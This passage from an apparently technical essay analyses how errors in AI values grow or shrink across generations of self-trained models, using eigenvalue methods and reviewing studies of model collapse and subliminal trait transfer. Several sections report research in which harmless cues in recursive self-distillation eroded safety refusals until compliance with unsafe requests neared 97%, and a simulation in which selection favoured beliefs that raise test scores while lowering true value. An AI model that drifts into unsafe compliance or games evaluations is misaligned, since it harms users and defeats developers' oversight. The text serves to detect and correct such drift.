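A developer who finds the coefficients 1.8 and −0.65 from the measurements can solve x² = 1.8x − 0.65 to get 0.5 and 1.3. Because 1.3 is greater than 1, the developer can detect the expansion while the total difference is still shrinking.

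Such early detection requires very precise measurements. If the starting change has length 1, the part of d₁ that points in a new direction is only 0.08 long. Noise of 0.0025 in each of the 1,000 value numbers would have the same total length. A real Jacobian would also have many different eigenvalues, so the developer would need more than two handovers.

### Estimating growth from past models

A company that has already trained several generations might hope to estimate the Jacobian from its records, without new experiments. Dynamic mode decomposition, a method from the study of fluid flow, does this kind of estimation. In *On Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, Tu, Rowley and colleagues (2013) describe it as finding the matrix that best turns a set of "before" measurements into the matching "after" measurements. The eigenvalues of that matrix estimate the rates of growth and decay.

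For AI models, "before" would be the error in one generation and "after" would be the error in the next. If the intended values are uncertain, the developer can instead use the changes between successive generations, which follow the same linear rule except that any constant push cancels out.

The pairs can come from more than one chain. Tu and colleagues combined five runs of an experiment on turbulent flow behind a flat plate and found a fourth frequency that did not appear in a single run. Several short chains of models could similarly replace one long chain, provided that they all used the same recipe.

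The main obstacle is that there are too few pairs. A chain of seven models supplies six before-and-after pairs, which can show what happens in at most six independent directions. If there are 1,000 value numbers, the method still produces a complete matrix by choosing the smallest one that fits the data. This gives every direction perpendicular to the "before" measurements a factor of zero.

An expanding direction can look perfectly corrected when the records contain no errors along it. Suppose the true Jacobian has 0.85 on the diagonal and 0.35 off it, and the only recorded error is (1, −1), which becomes (0.5, −0.5). The fitted matrix has 0.25 on the diagonal and −0.25 off it, with eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0. The eigenvalue of 0 is for the direction (1, 1), where the true eigenvalue is 1.2. Before trusting a small eigenvalue, a developer should check that the records contain errors in its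 direction.

The method can also fail when measurements are missing. Tu and colleagues give the example of a standing wave, where the method reports simple growth or decay even though the data oscillate. Something similar could happen with two value numbers whose errors swap between them and grow by 10% at each handover. If the developer measures only one of the numbers, the readings might be 1, 0, −1.21, 0 and 1.46. Every before-and-after pair then contains a zero, so the best-fitting factor is also zero. Tu and colleagues suggest joining each measurement and the next into a single vector, which in this case recovers the correct growth factor of 1.1.

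Ecologists have a related method that needs no deliberate disturbance. Weinans, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Finding the direction of lowest resilience in multivariate complex systems*, look for the combination of variables that recovers most slowly from natural fluctuations. A slow direction shows up in the data as higher autocorrelation, meaning that successive measurements resemble each other, and higher variance, because the fluctuations accumulate.

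A direction with random disturbances of variance 1 has a long-run variance of 1.3 if its eigenvalue is 0.5, and 10.3 if its eigenvalue is 0.95. But variance alone can mislead, because disturbances three times as large would raise the variance at eigenvalue 0.5 to 12. Weinans and colleagues found that autocorrelation was more reliable than variance when disturbances were uneven, although it also failed when the differences were large, and it needed measurements close together in time.

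They tested both methods on simulations of plants in three connected patches, vegetation in four regions of the Sahara, and a network of five genes. The methods needed about 60,000 time points to find a reliable direction in each of the first two simulations, and about 20,000 in the gene network. These points were close together in time, so 60,000 of them don't correspond to 60,000 AI generations. But even if a single number described an AI's values and could be measured perfectly, a developer would need about 150 successive generations to distinguish an eigenvalue of 0.95 from 1 with reasonable confidence.

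The ecological method also assumes that the system has a stable resting point, which is what a developer wants to establish. Weinans and colleagues suggest that the method might still indicate the direction in which a system will lose its stability. It is therefore better suited to spotting a contracting direction that is close to expanding than to proving that no direction expands.

### Starting where supervision is thin

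A developer who can run only a few experiments can begin with directions that have a low supervision ratio. Under the toy recipe with equal amounts of each and a selection gain of 1.2, errors grow wherever the ratio is below 0.2. The developer could estimate the ratio for each direction, then run paired lineages for those near or below 0.2.

The amount of data on a subject is a poor guide to how much supervision it provides. Bhatia and colleagues found that in two popular datasets of preferred and rejected responses, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, the two responses in a pair usually expressed similar values and differed mostly in length, tone or style. A large preference dataset may therefore do little to correct a model's values.

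Most of the value changes that Bhatia and colleagues measured after training on these datasets were modest, but SimPO training on UltraFeedback raised support on climate change by 0.27. Thin supervision is a reason for a developer to test a direction, but it doesn't measure the direction's eigenvalue.

Their procedure for examining a dataset could help with the estimate. For each test question, they retrieved the examples closest to it in meaning and had a language model classify the position each example took. A developer could do the same for the outside data and the model-made data, then compare how strongly each favours one position.

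Testing only thinly supervised directions would miss hidden influences, like the number sequences that passed a liking for owls from one model to another. Paired lineages with random starting changes can find some of these, because the developer does not have to guess the direction in advance. It makes sense to split the budget between thinly supervised directions and random ones.

### Growth that does not last

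As in the earlier example of one-way influence, growth can be a false alarm, and it can last for several generations. Suppose two value numbers each keep 80% of their own error at a handover, and the second also adds five times its error to the first. The Jacobian is

[[0.8, 5], [0, 0.8]],

where each inner bracket is one row. Both eigenvalues are 0.8, so every small error eventually dies out. But an error of 1 in the second number produces an error of 5 in the first after one handover, 8 after two and 9.6 after three. It peaks at 10.2 in generations 4 and 5, and does not fall below 1 until generation 23.

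Such temporary growth is possible when a matrix is non-normal, meaning that it has no complete set of perpendicular eigendirections. Trefethen and Embree (2005), in *Spectra and Pseudospectra*, show that the spectral radius determines how fast the powers of a matrix grow or shrink in the long run, but not how they behave before then. In one of their examples, a model of a Boeing 767 with a dangerous vibration, engineers had found control settings that made all the eigenvalues stable, yet a disturbance could still grow more than 96,000-fold before it faded. Trefethen and Embree judged that the system would probably be unstable in practice.

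Temporary growth could be harmful in a chain of models too. With the Jacobian above, an initial error of 0.01 grows to just over 0.1, which is enough to leave the basin in the earlier thin-direction example.

How the growth factor changes from one handover to the next helps tell temporary growth apart from a true expanding direction. The following table compares a random change in the 1,000-direction saddle with an error of (0, 1) in the stable system.

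| Handover | Growth factor in the saddle | Growth factor in the stable system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 5.06 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 1.16 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

After three handovers, the stable system looks far more dangerous than the saddle, but by the sixth its growth factor has dropped below 1, while the saddle's has levelled off at 1.3. A developer should therefore continue a paired lineage until the growth factor settles, whether early results look alarming or reassuring.

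Non-normality also makes eigenvalues very sensitive to measurement error. Few developers could measure a cross-effect as small as 0.01, but if the zero in the Jacobian above were really 0.01, the larger eigenvalue would be 1.02 instead of 0.8, and the system would have an expanding direction.

One way to allow for this is to calculate the pseudospectrum, which the University of Oxford's *Pseudospectra Introduction* describes as the set of eigenvalues of all matrices within a chosen distance of the original. If the eigendirections are perpendicular, a change of size 0.01 in the matrix moves the eigenvalues by at most 0.01. Otherwise they can move much further, as they do here. A developer who has estimated a Jacobian should check whether any matrix within the measurement error has an eigenvalue above 1.

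### Recipes that are stable only on their own

Eigenvalues describe a handover that stays the same, but developers keep changing their methods. Consider two training recipes with the Jacobians

[[0.5, 2], [0, 0.5]] and [[0.5, 0], [2, 0.5]].

Each of the two recipes has eigenvalues of 0.5, so a chain that always used the same one would be stable. The first recipe adds twice the error in the second value number to the error in the first. The second recipe does the reverse.

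If the developer alternates the two recipes, an error of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0.5), then (1, 4.25), then (9, 2.125), then (4.5, 19.1). The combined effect of two handovers has an eigenvalue of about 4.5. Alternating the recipes creates a loop through which an error can feed back into itself. Neither recipe has this loop on its own, so a developer who tested each one separately for a hundred generations would find nothing wrong.

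For a changing recipe, the largest Lyapunov exponent measures the long-run average growth rate of small errors. To estimate it, the developer takes the natural logarithm of the growth factor at each handover and averages the results over a long chain. A positive average means errors grow, and a negative one means they shrink. In the alternating example, the exponent is ln(4.5) / 2, or about 0.75, so errors roughly double at each handover on average. For either recipe alone, the exponent is ln(0.5), or about −0.69.

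Alternation can also help. In the earlier example, the eigenvalue for one direction alternates between 1.3 and 0.7, and the exponent is about −0.05.

An estimate from a short chain can have the wrong sign. In the earlier example of temporary growth, the average over the first five handovers is 0.47, but the long-run value is −0.22. An estimate is also a poor guide to the future if the next recipes differ from past ones. Developers can at least test planned recipes in the order they intend to use them.

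### Measuring the same values in every generation

All of these procedures require the developer to measure values in the same way throughout the chain. Bhatia and colleagues built such a measure to find out when a model acquires its values during training. They started with 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries and selected 550 questions that call for a value judgement, with 50 on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration and climate change.

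At each stage of training, the model answered every question five times. The language model GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Its classifications agreed with human judgement on 92% of a sample of 100 answers. Averaging these estimates over each topic gives three numbers that add up to 1. With 11 topics, the value vector has 33 numbers, of which 22 can vary independently.

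Bhatia and colleagues report two quantities for each topic. Drift magnitude is the change in the average probability of a position between the start and end of a training phase. Drift time is the share of the phase that passes before the probability comes close to its highest or lowest value.

They found that the first phase, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, largely sets its values. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the probability of a neutral position on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of that change came within the first 9% of the phase. Training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and responses, barely changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive position by 0.15.

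These results resemble a single handover, because the responses in WildChat came from an older model, GPT-3.5, which tended to give neutral answers. But Bhatia and colleagues followed stages in the training of individual models, not a chain of generations. A training step and a handover are different maps, so it would be a mistake to estimate a Jacobian by treating a hundred such stages as a hundred handovers.

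A precise estimate could take a lot of testing. If the 250 answers on a topic in their study were independent and the model was evenly split between two positions, the measured probability would have a standard error of about 0.03. Suppose a developer adds an error of 0.1 to one lineage. After one handover, the lineages would differ by 0.095 if the eigenvalue is 0.95 and by 0.105 if it is 1.05. Telling these apart would take about 20,000 answers from each model. After ten handovers, the differences would be 0.06 and 0.16, and 250 answers would be just about enough, provided that training added little noise.

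Zhang and colleagues' value scores for successive releases in a model family could serve as before-and-after pairs for dynamic mode decomposition. Because they scored ten values, a developer would need at least ten independent pairs. The releases would also need comparable training recipes, because the method assumes that the same map takes each release's values to those of the next.

Behavioural questions cover only the values somebody has thought to ask about. Looking inside the model might reveal others. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. People can often interpret individual features, so a feature linked to flattery, for example, might measure flattery in every generation.

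Gupte and colleagues tested whether a dictionary made for the first generation still describes later ones. They kept the dictionary unchanged while Pythia-160M was trained on its own text for five generations. Compared with the lineage trained on real text, the dictionary reconstructed the model's internal activity less and less accurately. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, an early layer stayed mostly stable, a middle layer changed moderately and a late layer changed a lot.

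Retraining the dictionary for each generation restored most of the accuracy in both models. In Pythia, however, Gupte and colleagues still found it harder than in the comparison lineage to detect various concepts using only the best one, two or five features. Detection using all the features worked about as well as before, so the information was still there but spread over more features. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after retraining.

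They explain the result with a simplified linear autoencoder. Rotating the features within the space they span leaves the reconstruction the same but changes each feature's reading. Suppose a value stays constant while the matching feature turns by 30 degrees per generation. The reading would fall from 1 to 0.87, then 0.5, then 0, which would look as if the handovers were correcting an error. Reconstruction quality would not reveal the rotation, so the developer would also need to check in each generation that the feature still predicts the behaviour it is supposed to measure.

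## What experiments on chains of models have shown

Researchers have not yet measured a full Jacobian of an AI model's values. Most experiments on chains of models follow a single trait or a few test scores, usually for ten generations or fewer. Several show properties changing at very different rates. Growth is harder to interpret, because an error can grow by compounding across generations or because an outside influence keeps adding to it.

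### When a judge chooses the training data

In one experiment, a researcher trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code, then trained each model further in repeated rounds. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those two. The researcher then used separate prompts to measure the value on a scale from 0 to 1. For gambling, the score was the share of answers that chose the risky option.

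Two measurements predicted much of what happened. Spread is the standard deviation of the six answers' value scores, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The forecast for one round is

change in value ≈ spread × agreement.

The judge's choices leave the average unchanged if all six answers have the same score or if its preferences are unrelated to the value. The best two of six draws from a bell curve lie, on average, 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close enough to 1 that the formula needs no further constant.

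Over 367 rounds, this product explained about 80% of the variation in how far the kept answers differed from the full set. The researcher forecast the final value of each run using only measurements from the first round, with an average error of 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Most of the change happened in the first few rounds.

In one run, changing the judge reversed the movement. With a base model as judge, the taste for gambling had climbed almost to the top of the scale. The researcher then replaced that judge with a rule that always chose the least risky answer, which set agreement to −1, and the taste for gambling came back down. A single run shows only that such a reversal is possible.

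A judge that always favours risk supplies only a push if the spread stays constant, because its preference does not depend on the model's error. But the spread shrinks when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a small share v of answers are risky, so that about 6v of the sets of six contain one risky answer. If the judge keeps two answers from each set and always keeps the risky one, half of the kept answers in those sets are risky. If training reproduces the kept answers, the risky share becomes about 6v × 1/2 = 3v.

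If a model never gambles, a judge with a fixed preference for risky answers has none to keep, so a risky share of 0 is a fixed point. The eigenvalue there is 3, which means a small risky share roughly triples each round. A share of 0.001 would grow to about 0.08 in four rounds. Selection can therefore amplify a rare behaviour even when the judge doesn't share the model's error.

### Runs that differed only by chance

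The forecasts were wrong mainly because agreement changed during a run. A judge's agreement depends on the answers it is judging, and training keeps changing those answers. In one group of runs that differed only in random seed, this was enough to move some values up and others down.

An unstable point could produce such a split. Suppose the judge slightly favours risk when the model gambles more than half the time and slightly disfavours it otherwise, with agreement equal to the value minus 0.5. The spread near 0.5 is about 0.5, so a value of 0.60 rises to about 0.65 and a value of 0.40 falls to about 0.35. The distance from 0.5 grows by half each round, so small chance differences decide which way a run near 0.5 goes.

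But agreement could also drift for reasons unrelated to the value. The runs would then move apart without any point repelling them, and the typical gap between two runs would grow more slowly than exponentially. When the researcher added random noise to the forecasts, the simulated runs ended about as scattered as the real ones, with a standard deviation of 0.387 compared with 0.370 for the real runs. Noise may therefore explain much of the scatter, although the comparison did not look at the group that split separately.

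A real tipping point in these runs would be more like the border between two basins, with the model ending up cautious on one side and reckless on the other. It would not be a saddle at the intended values. Starting paired lineages on either side of the suspected point would show whether the gap between them grows in proportion to its size.

### Test scores that only partly track true value

A judge can also agree with one measure of a value while missing what people care about. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) explored this with simulated populations instead of trained models. Each simulated model holds a set of beliefs. Every belief has a true value and an effect on the model's test score, and the correlation between the two is ρ. Models with higher test scores leave more copies in the next generation.

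In the simplest version, the average final test score was between 0.39 and 0.43 at every ρ, but the average true value ranged from −0.03 at ρ = 0 to 0.40 at ρ = 1. A developer who saw only the test scores could hardly have told which populations had high true values.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the test score but has a negative true value. Before any selection, the expected share of such beliefs is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the correlation between test score and true value. This share is 25% at ρ = 0 and still about 10% at ρ = 0.8. When the test was unrelated to true value, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35%.

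Another version draws beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive clusters. When 10% came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of beliefs in the final population were classified as deceptive. This doesn't establish threefold growth, because the 32% includes any belief with a negative value and a positive test effect, and some of those can come from the neutral cluster.

Without mutation, selection can only change the proportions of the beliefs the first models held. Mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with new ones, raised the final test score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96. With mutation, stronger selection lowered the average true value slightly, from −0.058 to −0.083. Eicher's results show how test scores and true value can diverge over generations, but the size of the gap depends on the invented distributions of beliefs.

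### Code models that review their own work

Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, ran a similar comparison on trained models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a review selected 5,000 of them, and the model trained on the selection. Some reviews used a fixed outside check, either whether a program compiled or whether it met rules on length and repetition. In others, the model judged its own code, either by how predictable it found the code or by rating it "good" or "bad".

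The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two sets of short programming problems. Each score is the share of attempts that solved the problem.

| Review | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 0.372 | 0.582 |
| None | 0.043 | 0.082 |
| Program compiles | 0.098 | 0.127 |
| Length and repetition rules | 0.085 | 0.098 |
| Model finds the code predictable | 0.085 | 0.101 |
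| Model rates the code "good" | 0.122 | 0.071 |

All four models in the study ended below their starting scores under every kind of review. No single kind of review was best in every case, and some led to lower scores than no review at all. For example, StarCoder2-3B ended with 0.172 on MBPP+ without review, but with 0.074 when its programs had to compile.

The compile check preserved the property it tested. Song and colleagues ran 500 generated programs, ignoring failures caused by missing libraries. With the check, 88% ran after the first round and 89% after the tenth. Without review, the share fell from 55% after the first round to 35% after the fifth. Even with the check, the models became much worse at solving problems. An outside check can therefore keep one property steady while another gets worse, which is a form of uneven correction.

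Song and colleagues also report that acceptance scores under the good-or-bad review rose while correctness fell. The pass rates in their tables cannot show this, because that review always kept the top quarter of the programs. Pass rates did rise when the 1.1-billion-parameter model SantaCoder selected code by predictability, from 17% in the first round to 24% in the fifth, while the model's MBPP+ score fell from 0.143 to 0.032. In StarCoder2-3B, the pass rate under the predictability review barely changed as the scores fell, so rising acceptance is not a universal warning sign.

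Suppose a model writes a program with probability p and its self-review accepts the program with probability r. The program's share of the training data is then proportional to p × r. A short proof shows that if r is the same for every program the model is likely to write, it cancels, and training is the same as with no review. Something close to this happened in Qwen2.5-Coder's fifth round, when 32% of the self-approved programs ran, compared with 33% of unreviewed ones.

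If the review is useless, the selection gain returns to 1, so the review does not by itself make errors grow, but each round could still add new ones.

Adding a small amount of fresh, verified data did not stop the model's score from falling. With only a check that programs ran, the model kept 25% of its starting score after five rounds. When fresh data also made up 5% of the training examples, it kept 18%. If outside and model-made examples supervised correctness equally well, the imitation formula would give an eigenvalue of 0.95. Five rounds would then correct less than a quarter of an existing error, and new errors could easily outweigh that correction.

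### Concentration without growth

Song and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the loss of variety in the models' code. They represent each program as a point in a space and use a covariance matrix, Σ, to describe how widely the points spread in each direction. They then assume that every round changes the spread in the same linear way:

next Σ = A × present Σ × Aᵀ.

Here A transforms the difference between any two programs, much as the Jacobian transforms an error. Aᵀ is the transpose of A. After t rounds, A has been applied t times.

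The proof in their appendix assumes that A is symmetric, has no negative eigenvalues, and shares its eigendirections with the initial spread. If the two largest eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.6, the ratio of the variance in the first direction to that in the second grows by a factor of (0.9/0.6)² = 2.25 each round. After five rounds, the ratio is about 58 times its original value. Most of the remaining variance comes to lie along one direction, an effect called spectral concentration.

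Both eigenvalues in this example are below 1, so the spread shrinks in every direction. A saddle and an attractor with uneven contraction rates would both leave most of the variation along one direction. Finding this pattern in a chain's outputs therefore does not establish that errors grow along that direction.

The formula in the main text does not require A to be symmetric. It raises A's singular values to the power t. These values measure how much A stretches vectors along certain perpendicular directions. The formula works for one round but generally fails over several, because A can turn a stretched vector away from the direction that the next round stretches most.

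In the earlier example of temporary growth, the Jacobian [[0.8, 5], [0, 0.8]] has singular values of about 5.12 and 0.12. The main-text formula therefore implies that an error could be about 12 million times as large after ten rounds, whereas the true maximum is about 6.7 times. The appendix result is sound under its assumptions, but a real handover need not be symmetric.

### Which parts of language disappear first

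Some of the clearest evidence of uneven rates concerns language. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on model-written text for ten generations. Each generation started as a fresh copy of the original model and was trained on up to 50,000 passages from its predecessor, so changes could pass between generations only through the text.

Rare sentence patterns disappeared much faster than common ones. In LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity after ten generations, while the most common quarter kept 88%. If the rates had been constant, each generation would have multiplied diversity by about 0.89 in the rarest quarter and 0.99 in the most common.

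How long a pattern survived also depended on its function. Patterns that rely on context, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average. Forms such as passives and comparatives lasted 6.1, and basic sentence structures 8.7. Some irregular English verbs became regular. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, but the much more common "went" mostly survived.

Compositionality, the tendency for sentences with similar meanings to have similar structures, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 in three generations and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. A developer who stopped after the third generation would have reported an improvement. When a larger model selected the most informative and consistent passages, the final score was 0.48. Discarding the same share of passages at random gave 0.33, so it mattered which passages were kept.

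A chain passing near a saddle would also improve early and then decline. However, the decline did not keep accelerating, and the chain may have been approaching a different resting point. Chains that began with unusually regular text started at 0.52 and ended at 0.33, close to the 0.31 at which the ordinary chains ended. This suggests an attractor, because the chains reached similar values from different starting points.

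The theory of iterated learning predicts this kind of endpoint. As Guo and colleagues recount, Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that a chain of Bayesian learners, each learning from data the previous one produced, converges to the learners' prior, which is what they expect before seeing any data.

For example, suppose each learner estimates how often speakers use a certain form. It sees n examples from its predecessor, and its prior carries as much weight as k examples with an average of m. The expected next value is

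(n × present value + k × m) / (n + k).

Each generation therefore multiplies the distance from m by n / (n + k). If k is 5, the factor is 0.95 with 100 examples and 0.67 with 10. The starting point's influence fades fastest where there are fewest examples, which fits the early loss of rare patterns.

All these factors are below 1, so the chain is stable, but it settles at the prior, which may differ from the values its developers intended. If a model's prior leans towards flattery, for instance, a chain that learns only from its own output would end up flattering. The point where the chain settles would be displaced, even though none of the factors produces expansion. Guo and colleagues regard the match between language models and Bayesian learners as a structural correspondence, not a proven equivalence.

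One of their measurements, a fall in the Zipf exponent from 1.07 to 0.82, is harder to interpret. The exponent measures how steeply word frequency drops from common words to rare ones, so a lower value on its own indicates a flatter distribution, but they treat it as a sign of narrowing.

### A hidden trait over ten generations

Cloud and colleagues' owl experiment covered only one handover. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) listed what happens to such traits over several handovers as a question worth investigating. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) then followed a liking for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

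The researchers fine-tuned three teacher models to prefer owls. Each teacher continued number sequences, a filter removed every answer that contained words, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on the rest. That copy then generated the number sequences used to train the next model. The researchers asked the model in each generation to choose an animal and measured how far its internal activity had moved in the direction typical of owl-loving teachers.

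| | Teachers | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention owls | 100% | 56% | 21% |
| Internal signal, as a share of the teacher's | 1 | 0.71–0.80 | 0.56–0.58 |

The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, so the trait clearly persisted, but it kept shrinking. On average, each handover multiplied the rate of owl answers by 0.86 between generations 1 and 5 and by 0.93 between generations 5 and 10. For the internal signal, the factors were 0.955 and 0.985.

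The decay factor moves closer to 1 over time, so a single eigenvalue does not describe this decay. A constant factor of 0.985 would reduce the internal signal to 0.15 of the teacher's by generation 100, whereas the curve that Vo and colleagues fitted predicts 0.45. Ten generations are too few to show whether the trait eventually disappears or settles at a permanent level.

The chains may also pass on the trait unusually well, since the researchers chose two of the three teachers because much of their output passed the filter. In a wider test of eight teachers, all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. Models with identical behaviour scores can therefore supply their successors with very different amounts of data.

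The trait could also persist without appearing in behaviour at all. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions used in training, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but the internal signal remained. Adding one of these models' internal shifts to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers under the same conditions. A behavioural test run without the instructions could therefore have wrongly indicated that the trait was fully corrected.

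### Transmission is not amplification

A trait that survives a handover has an eigenvalue above zero, but not necessarily above 1. Cloud and colleagues' theory suggests that traits survive without growing. They proved that if student and teacher start from the same model, a small enough step of imitation cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever data it uses. Moving towards the teacher can pass on an error, but it gives no reason to expect the student's error to exceed the teacher's. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the theory assumes a single training step, while real training takes many.

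Vo and colleagues describe a related experiment by Roe and colleagues (2026) that had similar results for seven other traits. Each round again restarted from the original model. The traits decayed or held steady, and in the rare runs where one grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. Restarting may limit growth because it discards any change that does not show up in the data. Vo and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment using preference training and no restarts, to see whether a trait can then grow stronger.

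Hidden traits may sometimes pass between models without the shared base model that Cloud and colleagues found necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports later work in which traits also passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. So changing the base model between generations might not block every hidden trait.

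*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) comes closest to measuring part of a Jacobian. Its "trait-transfer matrix" records how a trait in the teacher, such as a favourite colour, changes the probability of each possible trait in the student. The traits form clusters, so a teacher with one preference can give its student a related one.

Clusters matter because errors that seem to shrink when each trait is considered alone can grow when the traits affect one another. If each of five related traits kept 0.4 of its own error and added 0.2 of that error to each of the other four, an equal error in all five would grow by 20% per handover. The probabilities of different favourite colours could not all grow like this, because they must add up to 1, but errors in separate traits such as flattery and overconfidence could. The transfer matrix describes one handover from prompted teachers,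 so we don't know whether any real cluster behaves this way.

Work on the mechanism suggests that a trait can pass from teacher to student through very few internal directions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes what the student learns as a steering vector, a direction that produces a trait when added to a model's internal activity. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, adding the teachers' shared direction at one of the model's 28 layers made the original model mention owls in up to 98% of answers, compared with fewer than 4% for random directions. An error confined to one direction out of thousands can therefore change behaviour almost completely.

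### Unsafe behaviour that grew

Narrow training can also have broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on insecure code became misaligned on unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. Their training data contained the bad behaviour, but Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, produced broad misalignment starting from safe answers.

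In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher sees a prompt with an extra cue, and the student learns to give the same answer without the cue. The updated student becomes the next teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated this cycle on 20 harmful requests, all of which the initial models had refused or answered safely. The cue was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

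With "Excellent" as the cue, compliance with a separate set of 440 unsafe requests rose from 26% to 94% in Phi-4 14B and from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 14B. Performance on mathematics and instruction following did not decline, so a developer who tracked only those abilities would have missed the loss of safety.

These figures come from the most misaligned stage of training at which the models still gave coherent answers. With further training, their answers eventually became meaningless. The effect also depended on the cue, since "Do not help with my request" left compliance about the same or lowered it.

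More realistic feedback also caused the problem. When a simulated user commented on each answer and praised the initial refusals, Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 55%. When the user instead attached a general recommendation to each prompt, compliance reached 64%. Harmless prompts could cause the problem too. Randomly chosen ones had no such effect, but ones that the researchers selected with a gradient-based method raised compliance to 83%, so reading each training example for harmful content would not have revealed the danger.

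This is the strongest evidence of a safety failure that accumulates over rounds, but it does not establish an expanding direction. The teacher saw the cue in every round, so a steady push from the cue could have moved the model a little further each time. However, the harmless cues did not raise compliance in the initial models, so they could not have been pushing directly on compliance from the start.

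The cue may instead have changed something else, such as how answers begin, until the refusals stopped. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that most of the change in the model's predictions was in the first few words or word fragments. Comparing paired lineages with the same cue, one starting slightly more willing to comply, would help separate these explanations. If the gap between them grew while both were still mostly refusing, the error would be amplifying itself.

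The effect was stronger in larger models. Of six Qwen3 models, the smallest (0.6 billion parameters) ended up less compliant than it began, while compliance rose by 64 percentage points in the largest (32 billion). A handover that is safe for a small model may therefore not be safe for its larger successor.

### Growth caused by repeated random numbers

The clearest demonstration of errors reinforcing themselves involves repeated phrases. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced a rapid loss of variety in some self-training chains to the random numbers that the software used to choose words. With a fixed seed, the software used the same random numbers for every answer in a batch and in every later generation.

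The random numbers led the model to pick certain words at certain positions. Training on the resulting text made those words more likely, and when the same random numbers were used again, the model picked them by an even larger margin. In StableLM-2-1.6B, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations, and one phrase ended up in at least 99% of the texts.

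Liu and Han then tested the two parts of the cause separately. Changing the shared seed each generation kept the unique share at 0.955. Giving every answer its own seed, but reusing those seeds each generation, kept it at 0.998. The rapid loss occurred only when the random numbers were both shared within a generation and repeated in the next, so a developer who tested only one of these conditions would have missed the amplification.

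The training also made the error part of the model. After three generations of repetition, Liu and Han gave each answer its own seed. Most of the variety returned, but the favoured phrase still opened 46% of the texts.

This fault makes other chain experiments harder to trust, because Liu and Han found signs of it in the published data of a peer-reviewed study that trained Gemma-2-27B on its own output. Even after they corrected the seeds so that random numbers did not repeat, three of the eight models they tested became incoherent within three generations, though their variety scores stayed high.

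Developers who compare paired lineages deliberately reuse random seeds to reduce noise, so they can easily reuse them in the wrong place. The two lineages can share seeds, but each answer and each generation within a lineage needs its own. Otherwise the experiment could create the growth it is meant to detect.

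## Correcting an expanding direction, and the limits of doing so

To stop errors from growing in a direction, the developer has to change the handover itself. Under the toy recipe for selected data, errors in a direction shrink if

r > λ(g − 1),

where r is the supervision ratio, λ is the amount of model-made data per unit of outside data, and g is the selection gain. The developer can therefore raise r, cut λ or lower g.

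### Three ways to reverse the growth

The poorly supervised direction from the earlier example has r = 0.05, λ = 1 and g = 1.2, so its eigenvalue, λg / (r + λ), is 1.14.

| Change | r | λ | g | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.14 |
| More outside supervision | 0.25 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Less model-made data | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| No amplification | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
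| A smaller change to all three | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.98 |

Raising r above 0.2 stops the growth, but a developer should set it higher. Suppose the people who write the new outside examples all make the same mistake, of size d. The error then settles at r·d / (r − λ(g − 1)). With r at 0.25 this is 5d, because selection keeps amplifying the mistake and supervision is only slightly stronger than that effect. With r at 1 the error is only 1.25d.

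Cutting λ below 0.25 also stops the growth. Outside data would then make up more than four-fifths of the training mix instead of half, so the developer would have to give up most of the model-made data. The cut slows or reverses growth in every direction that outside data supervise, including ones nobody has identified. It has no effect where r is zero, because the eigenvalue there equals g at any λ.

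*Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a safe ratio of real to model-made data, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* concludes that the limit depends on the task. In the toy recipe, the limit also differs between directions of the same model. With g = 1.2, the limit on λ is 20 where r is 4, and 0.25 where r is 0.05.

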